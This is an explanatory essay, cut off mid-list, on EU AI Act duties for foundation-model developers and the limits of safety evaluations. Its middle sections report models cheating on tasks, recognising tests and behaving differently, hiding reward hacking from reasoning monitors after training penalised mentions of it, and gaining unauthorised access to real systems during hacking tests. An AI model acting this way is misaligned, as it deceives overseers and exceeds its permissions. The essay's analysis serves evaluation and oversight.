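# Regulating foundation-model developers before evaluation standards exist

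## The rules, the missing standards and the question they raise

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on very broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about a contract. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws in Europe and the United States now require the developers of the most capable models, the companies that train them and make them available, to assess and reduce the serious risks these models pose. No agreed technical standard yet exists for measuring those risks or deciding what result is good enough. How far can such laws change what developers do before such a standard exists?

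The European Union's AI Act set the world's first binding requirements for AI models on documentation, safety evaluation and the assessment of systemic risk, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface. European law has a long-established way of filling in technical detail, which makes the lack of evaluation standards easy to see. The Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and its developer a "provider".

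### Models, systemic risk and evaluations

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large dataset takes about that much arithmetic. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Providers' duties therefore fall mostly on the firms that train models from scratch.

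The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Nobody can measure these risks directly from a model, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has frontier capabilities, and it imposes the extra duties on that basis. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

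The proxy is rough. Soder and Prović point out that the drafters of the EU's interim code expected the extra duties to reach 5 to 15 companies at any time, while the threshold already caught about 33 models in mid-2025. (The two figures count different things, since one company can have several models over the line, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.)

An evaluation is a test or study meant to show what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. A developer might ask a model a few hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and count the correct answers. It might also hire specialists to try to bypass the model's safeguards through conversation, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. An evaluation standard would be an agreed document that sets out how to run and report such a test, and sometimes what result is good enough. Without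 one, each developer decides these things for itself. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) lists some of the choices involved: what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing.

The Act nonetheless assumes that standardised evaluation methods exist. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them "using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". "State of the art" is a legal benchmark meaning the best methods currently established, so it changes with practice. The requirement to use standardised protocols is harder to meet while no European standard for these models exists.

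### Who normally writes the detail

EU product law usually sets general requirements in the statute and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. *Standard Setting*, a guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022, with later updates), describes how this works for AI. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Experts from the national standards bodies draft a text in committee, and the national bodies comment on it and then vote. CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

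That last step makes the document a harmonised standard and gives it legal force. Authorities and courts then presume that a company following the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. This is called the presumption of conformity, and the European Commission describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority has to disprove conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that interprets the statute itself and complies in another way does not get the presumption.

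Standards work especially well for food. Experts can establish that a food is acceptably safe if a laboratory finds less than a certain number of parts per million of lead in a representative sample, and people who know nothing about toxicology can then apply that limit. Pouget and colleagues think the experts now writing AI standards are unlikely to manage anything similar, because the field is too diverse and lacks the decades of experience with stable types of product that food safety has. They expect AI standards to describe processes that still need expert judgement. If they are right, a standard would settle what a developer has to do but might not supply a number that separates safe from unsafe.

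Foundation models lack even that much, although the Act provides for it. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and obliges the Commission to issue requests for standards "without undue delay". For the model duties, though, the words "as applicable" qualify that obligation, which leaves the Commission some discretion.

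So far the Commission has used that room. It has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. By the Commission's own account, the work under way covers only high-risk AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. In the recitals of its request, the Commission also justifies the standards by the free movement of high-risk systems. Some of this work has been completed, but late. EN 18286, a quality management standard for the high-risk part of the Act, took effect in October 2026 after its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

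By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently still not requested standards for models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported in November 2025 that it wanted to try out the interim code first and draw on that experience, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The EU did amend the article on standards in the summer of 2026, through a package of changes whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the new paragraph calls for standards that help companies comply jointly with the high-risk rules and older product laws, and adds nothing for models.

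The duties, meanwhile, have arrived on schedule:

- On 1 August 2024 the Act entered into force, with its provisions to apply in stages, as the EU's diplomatic service notes in EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*.
- In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the European code), a voluntary way for providers to show compliance until standards exist.
- On 2 August 2025 the duties began to apply to providers placing new models on the market. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
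- On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists powers to request information, access a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, at the extreme, have a model withdrawn from the market. The same page describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with the formal powers in reserve.

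The European code stands in for the missing standards but has less legal weight, since only a harmonised standard carries the presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code gets a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, enforcement that focuses on whether the company follows it. A company that doesn't sign has to argue that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission decides whether they are.

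### Three kinds of rule

Whether a law can work before evaluation standards exist depends a good deal on the kind of rule it contains. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output appears.

A rule can prescribe a method, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation. For example, the law may require every new car to have seat belts. Such a rule is simple to check, because an inspector only has to look for the belts. But it can keep firms using a method after better ones have appeared, and it suits an industry badly if firms differ a lot or change their techniques often.

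A rule can instead prescribe a result. For example, the law may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer choose whether to improve ventilation, seal the machinery or use a different chemical. This is called performance-based regulation. Where feasible, it usually costs less than dictating the method, because each firm can look for the cheapest way to reach the target.

The remaining kind is the process duty, which they call management-based regulation. It requires a firm to plan, assess, document and act on risks, but prescribes no method or result. American meat plants have worked under such a duty since the US Department of Agriculture issued its rules in 1996. Each plant lists the hazards at each step of production, picks the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point. It also decides how often to check, writes down what it will do when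 a reading breaches a limit, and keeps records. Regulators offer examples, but the plant chooses its own limits and procedures and doesn't need advance approval of its plan.

Only a rule that prescribes a result needs a reliable measure of that result to work at all. An exposure limit, for example, can't be enforced if nobody can measure exposure. But an inspector can check for a seat belt, or compare a hazard plan with the plant's records, without knowing how much harm either has prevented.

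Coglianese and Lazer turn this into a two-part test. A result rule is viable if the government can measure the outcome cheaply, and a method rule is viable if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. Process duties make most sense where neither condition holds, because firms then know far more than the regulator about which actions lead to which harms, and a planning duty leaves the decisions to them. Foundation models seem to fit that description. The harm of interest is rare and very large, and although the developers are few and in some ways alike, their methods change too quickly for a prescribed technique to stay current. As the test would suggest, most of the Act's duties for the riskiest models are process duties: evaluate models, assess and mitigate risks, and report serious incidents.

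The theory assumes, however, that the government has at least a general understanding of what it wants to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer also stress that the benefits are only potential, since a firm has no particular reason to reveal what it knows or to carry out an expensive plan for the public's sake. Some laws do not even require firms to follow their plans, such as the Massachusetts law that makes heavy users of toxic chemicals draw up plans for using less.

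In meat plants, product testing backs up the process duty. Government inspectors can take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules however good its plan looked. The AI Office can run its own evaluations of models, but it has no agreed test comparable to meat sampling, and the duty to "mitigate" a risk leaves open how much mitigation is enough.

### Four answers

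Current answers differ on whether planning duties change a company's conduct when outsiders cannot check the result, and on who should bear the burden of not knowing how dangerous a model is.

- Process duties can steer developers now, because a regulator can check whether a company has planned, tested, documented and acted without first agreeing on a measure of risk. Coglianese and Lazer's analysis supports this in principle, so long as the regulator can get firms to build the public goal into their plans and then to carry them out.
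- Rules should wait for standards, since until somebody has written the detail a company cannot be sure what compliance means and an authority will struggle to enforce it evenly. Poland proposed a pause in enforcing the AI Act in June 2025, when, as Pouget and colleagues record, the high-risk standards were already running late.
- Interim rules mostly ratify what the industry already does, and Martino Lena argues that providers' own criteria still partly define both compliance and safety. Soder and Prović give this some support, finding that the risk framework in the European code mirrors policies which OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though they add that the code is more specific, for instance in requiring risk thresholds in advance.
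- The developer should have to prove that a model is safe, so that a missing measurement counts against release. This would turn the presumption of conformity on its head, and its difficulty is that without an agreed test nobody can say in advance what proof would be enough.

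## What tests of AI models can and cannot yet show

An evaluation standard for foundation models would have to settle what a test measures, how hard testers must try to bring out an ability, whether a second laboratory would get the same result, how a laboratory result relates to harm outside the laboratory, and at what level someone must act. As of late 2026, none of these questions has a settled answer. Making results repeatable mostly requires developers to share what they already know, but nobody has the knowledge needed to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

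Reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). The report is a survey of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### What to measure and how hard to try

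Testers find only the traits they think to test for. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) for it did not yet exist. Testers read the chain of thought for signs of cheating, which is less useful if a model can control what it writes there. A standard that listed the benchmarks available at the time would not have covered this trait.

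Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a better model would hardly score higher. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

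A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers wrote poor prompts, allowed too little computing time or left out a tool that a real user would have. The effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. A standard could set a minimum for it, such as a number of attempts, an amount of computing time and a list of tools. But elicitation has no natural stopping point, and a minimum that seems generous when a committee sets it may fall short of what an ordinary user can do a year later.

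Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, checked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, so part of that confidence depended on the developer's own statements. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

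The same review found that GPT-5 cheated on many tasks, which pushes scores the other way. Early in 2026 METR ran a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary of that exercise, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Whether such a success counts depends on the purpose of the test, because it is weak evidence of skill at the task but quite good evidence of how the model might behave on real work.

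### Whether anyone else would get the same result

Independent researchers can rarely rerun a developer's tests to check its safety claims. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, checking a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" requires the prompts, the exact version of the model and the scoring rules, but developers typically withhold the prompts. Checking a claim that outside experts found no dangerous help with biological weapons requires the experts' procedure and the developer's reason for setting the threshold where it did, and developers almost never publish either. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. The ranking of claims in their position paper is partly their own judgement, but the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they cite, is consistent with their conclusion. Developers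 averaged 40 points out of 100 on the index, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test material overlapped with its training data.

A model may have seen a test's answers in its training data, which could distort its score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examines a set of software and research tasks that METR uses to measure how long a job AI can complete. Around 34% of the underlying tasks (64) have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those are among the 97 tasks in the benchmark itself, so the size of any distortion is also unclear.

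Two laboratories can test the same prompts and report very different success rates. Suppose a particular attack gets past a model's safeguards 1% of the time. A laboratory that counts each attempt separately will report a success rate of 1%. Another that makes 100 independent attempts at each prompt, and counts the prompt as broken if any of them works, will report about 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues, in work that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, found that such choices often explain reported differences between systems better than the quality of the attacks does. Agreeing on how to count would remove much of the confusion and would not require any scientific advance.

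Publishing more documents does not necessarily let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another British group published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, partly because Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure that could be observed at the time.

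### From 300 clean trials to ten million uses

Suppose a developer puts a model through 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that chance is just under 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not rates below that. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/300. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, and 1 in 20 is the 5% left over.)

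If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. At ten million uses a day, that limit amounts to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also gives too low an upper limit for most real tests, because it assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten questions with thirty wordings each, the test may be closer to ten trials, which would raise the upper limit to about 26%.

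It also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the uses the developer cares about. If 1% of real uses are of a kind missing from the test, such as very long conversations or an unusual language, the test provides no information about them, and as far as the developer knows, every one could fail. That adds another 100,000 possible failures a day and roughly doubles the limit, and more trials of the old kind would not reduce the added part. Deliberate misuse is a worse problem, because an attacker searches for a prompt that works instead of picking prompts at random, and can then reuse it or pass it on.

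Rare failures of this kind have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. A random sample of 300 of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including even one. Anthropic later found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The review found nothing else as serious, but that finding depends on how reliably Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

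A known failure rate would still not show how much harm to expect. A model might correctly answer laboratory questions about a pathogen, but a novice with those answers might still lack the materials or practical skill to make a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 although they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Material obstacles may still hold novices back, but the report describes the size of this effect as difficult to assess.

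### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, or behaves as if it does. The worry is that such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the international report's experts as saying that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly".

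The calculation above is unreliable if a model can detect when it is being tested, and a larger sample can't fix that. Suppose a model would fail in 5% of real uses but detects nine tests out of ten and never fails in those. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.5%. About one time in five, 300 trials would show no failures at all, and the developer would then put the upper limit at 100,000 failures a day when the real number would be 500,000.

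Nobody has established how common evaluation awareness is, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The easiest measure is how often a model writes this in its reasoning, but that gives only a minimum, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. So the leading developers treat evaluation awareness as a routine threat to their results, but they have no agreed rate by which to correct for it.

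In March 2026, METR completed an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work (METR 2026). Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues what its developer intends. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on artificial tests, but it is available only after release.

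Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the four hacking incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and real organisations bore the consequences. A standard would therefore have to cover the test environment as well as the questions, and require somebody to check that the environment is sealed.

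### What happens when training targets the measure

A measure can also lose its meaning when a developer trains a model to do well on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear case, a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the checks but doesn't solve the problem.

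Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, according to the passage of Google's report that Cheng quotes. The share of cases in which the model did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would have taken the drop in mentions for a great improvement.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, and hacking rose in step with those features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. A monitor that caught only the open hacks would report a fall of about a tenth, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

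In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the affected run to stop mentioning it. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

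METR's check on GPT-5 relied on reading the model's reasoning, which works only if training has not rewarded or penalized what that reasoning says. If a regulator favored developers whose models seldom mention cheating, it would encourage developers to train their models not to mention it. It would do better to require developers to disclose whether they used any such training.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

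Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts so far to combine such evidence into a verdict. The 186-page report covers models up to 15 July 2026. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it did exist. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its February report.

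Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

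The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review, only minor points of wording and method.

The doubt about detection is the most serious criticism. If Anthropic's method would probably have given "low" for a more dangerous model too, then "low" carries little information, even if it is correct. The grounds for agreement are also a weakness, because a model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is safe for that reason only until a more capable one replaces it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year before, and the models have improved a great deal since.

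METR (2026) reached a similar judgment in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. In both cases METR could supplement the written evidence with its own knowledge of the models. A regulator without that knowledge would have had to choose between accepting a weak argument and rejecting a conclusion that was probably true.

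### Where to draw the line

Anthropic's report also shows how hard it is to apply a threshold once it has been set. The company's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by a factor of two. In August it told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

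The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

A standard could reduce such disputes by specifying how to handle uncertainty. It could require a developer to act once the upper end of its estimate reaches the threshold, or only once the central estimate does. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic's remark that a factor above two was plausible might have been enough to require action. The choice between the rules depends on how bad it is to act too late compared with acting too early, which can't be determined statistically. Whether the developer or the authority has to resolve the doubt is a separate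 legal question.

### Useful warnings and false assurance

One view is that tests are already good enough to guide decisions. The developers who strengthened their safeguards in 2025 did so because their tests could not rule out a danger, without first needing a precise estimate of the risk. Problems during testing can also prompt developers to act. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 it would slow its model development and overhaul its research and training systems, after an AI agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The same issue reported that OpenAI had delayed a model release, citing a safety review. The August decision gives this view less support than it appears to, because the hack surprised OpenAI's staff, so it was an accident in testing rather than a finding the test was meant to produce.

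Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. On this view, a certificate based on such results could do harm by giving people more confidence than the evidence supports.

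There is evidence that safeguards can be weaker than they appear. Anthropic disclosed in August that a filter for dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Panfilov and colleagues, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, showed that models can give deceptive answers that every output-based monitor they tested failed to detect.

Tests give stronger evidence when they find a dangerous capability than when they don't. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, whatever the flaws of the test. A model that fails may still be capable of the task, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, may have chosen the wrong task or may have alerted the model that it was being tested. Tests therefore give better grounds for adding safeguards than for removing them, and a law that treated failure to find a dangerous capability as proof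 of safety would rely on the weaker kind of evidence.

### What a standard could fix now

Many of the problems with current testing have little to do with the limits of science. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors follow a standard process and report structure but choose their own methods and criteria. It also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a conclusion out of date within days or weeks.

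Secrecy doesn't have to prevent outside review of tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest releasing test material publicly by default, with confidential review where release would be dangerous. A developer that can't allow even confidential review could still describe its result, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. They propose this for papers at a scientific conference, but a regulator could apply the same rule to the reports it receives.

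| Subject | What a standard could require now | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Model version, scoring rules, number of attempts, known overlap with training data | Whether the test captures the danger at all |
| Access | Which models and records outsiders see, and who may redact their findings | How much access is enough to rule out deception |
| Test conditions | Tools, computing budget, safeguards on or off, a check that the environment is sealed | Whether more effort would have brought out more ability |
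| Security practice | Controls on copying the model, activity logs, regular checks that filters are running | Whether a well-funded attacker would still get through |

Even auditors with access may have to take some things on trust, and Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance based on how much. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

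No committee can yet set a safe level of risk for AI models the way food authorities set a limit for lead. It would need to know how often a given test result leads to real harm, and there are almost no cases of the gravest risks to learn from. It would also have to decide how much risk people should bear for the benefits of the technology, which isn't a technical question. If it set a threshold anyway, such as fewer than 1% failures on a fixed set of prompts, developers could train their models until they passed, and passing would then be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

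## How European law turns a general duty into specific steps

The AI Act requires the developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce the model's danger, but no European law limits how dangerous a model may be. The European code also requires the developer to write down its method, apply it and explain the result to the AI Office. The following example follows an invented model from planning to release to show how much these rules settle. The model's developer has signed the code, and the danger is that people could use the model for cyberattacks.

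### Which models the duties cover

The extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks could in principle show which models qualify, but a developer can start by checking its model against the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A common way to estimate the operations is:

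training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold of 10²⁵, while one with 400 billion parameters exceeds it at about 3.6 × 10²⁵. A model trained on that many tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it with about 24 trillion tokens.

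The invented model has 400 billion parameters, so its developer must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks from the day the model meets the threshold or the day the developer learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before they train a large model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so they can often tell in advance that it will meet the threshold. The best argument for counting operations is that anyone with the training plan can do it before the model exists, which is impossible with a test of hacking skill.

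However, the count leaves out much of what affects a model's abilities. If better methods halved the computation needed for the same abilities every year, a model as capable as the invented one would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 0.9 × 10²⁵ after two, when the presumption would no longer apply to it. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only that part. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text, a tenth of the invented model's total.

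Work done after training doesn't count either. A developer can give a finished model more time to reason or connect it to hacking tools, and the model may become much better at finding weaknesses in software without any more training operations. The formula also leaves out later rounds of training in which the model learns from rewards. The Act counts cumulative computation, so the developer has to add the computation from those rounds separately.

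The Commission can also designate a model that the count misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

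A developer that tries to rebut the presumption has to show that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The Commission has to reject the argument if the developer can't substantiate it, so at this one point in the law, missing measurements already count against the developer.

The Commission must also change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, when technical progress requires it. In the recital behind this power, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the threshold is "initial", and better algorithms and more efficient hardware are reasons to adjust it. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. Raising it would exempt older and weaker models from the extra duties, but also more of the efficient new ones.

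### From four duties to a written framework

Article 55 then imposes four duties on the developer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out in full:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
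- track and document serious incidents, and report them "without undue delay"
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Most of the numbers, tests and deadlines missing from the article come from the safety and security chapter of the European code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), divides the duties into ten commitments, beginning with a written framework for managing systemic risk.

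The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Since notification often comes before training ends, the AI Office should usually have the framework well before the model is released.

The code specifies what the framework must contain. For cyberattacks, the developer must say at what points in the model's life it will run quick tests, which levels of hacking ability it distinguishes, and what safeguards it will need at each level. It must also estimate when it expects one of its models to exceed the highest level they have reached so far. But the developer chooses the points, the levels and the safeguards, and its forecast may be a range of dates.

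The framework has to set out who is responsible for what, and the code is unusually definite about this. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research, product development or any other business activity that creates the risk. A developer that follows this rule and three similar ones on board oversight, risk management and internal checks presumably meets the requirement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still adds a detailed checklist, because this measure most needed clarification. An outsider can check an organisation chart without expertise in hacking, but the chart doesn't show whether anyone listens to the risk officer.

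Security against theft is the other subject on which the code is precise. The developer has to plan for attackers that include outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check at least every six months of who has access to unreleased models. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code can specify methods here because information security is an older field with established techniques, while no comparably established techniques exist for judging what the model could do in an attacker's hands.

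### Testing the model's hacking ability

Every developer that signs the code must assess four specified risks. One is "cyber offence", which the code defines as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier to carry out or much more damaging. For other risks, such as major accidents or the concentration of power, the developer draws up its own list and decides which entries are systemic.

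The developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, an amateur might use the model to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. In another, an experienced group might use it to attack a power grid. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, but the developer chooses them, and the choice affects all the later work. A developer that considers only the power grid may test for expert skills and overlook the help that an amateur would need.

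The code sets quality standards for tests but does not prescribe particular ones. Results must be accurate in the test setting, give evidence about behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. If those attackers could connect the model to hacking tools and let it run for days, the testers must do the same. They must also give the model the tools that its users will have.

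This partly solves the problem that elicitation has no natural stopping point, because testers can stop once they have matched the attacker's capabilities. But the developer decides how to describe the attacker, and describing a poorly equipped one makes the test easier.

The code is more specific about testers and their working conditions. A tester might qualify with a doctorate in a relevant field or three years of relevant work. For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing, and testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent external testers must also run tests. If the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

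None of this determines how many hacking tasks the model is given, how hard they are or what score should cause alarm. After the tests, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it may express the estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could therefore run different tests, reach different ratings and both follow the code.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

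To turn the estimate into a decision, the developer needs what the code calls systemic risk tiers. For cyberattacks it might define three:

1. The model helps a novice carry out known attacks.
2. The model finds new weaknesses in well-protected software without expert help.
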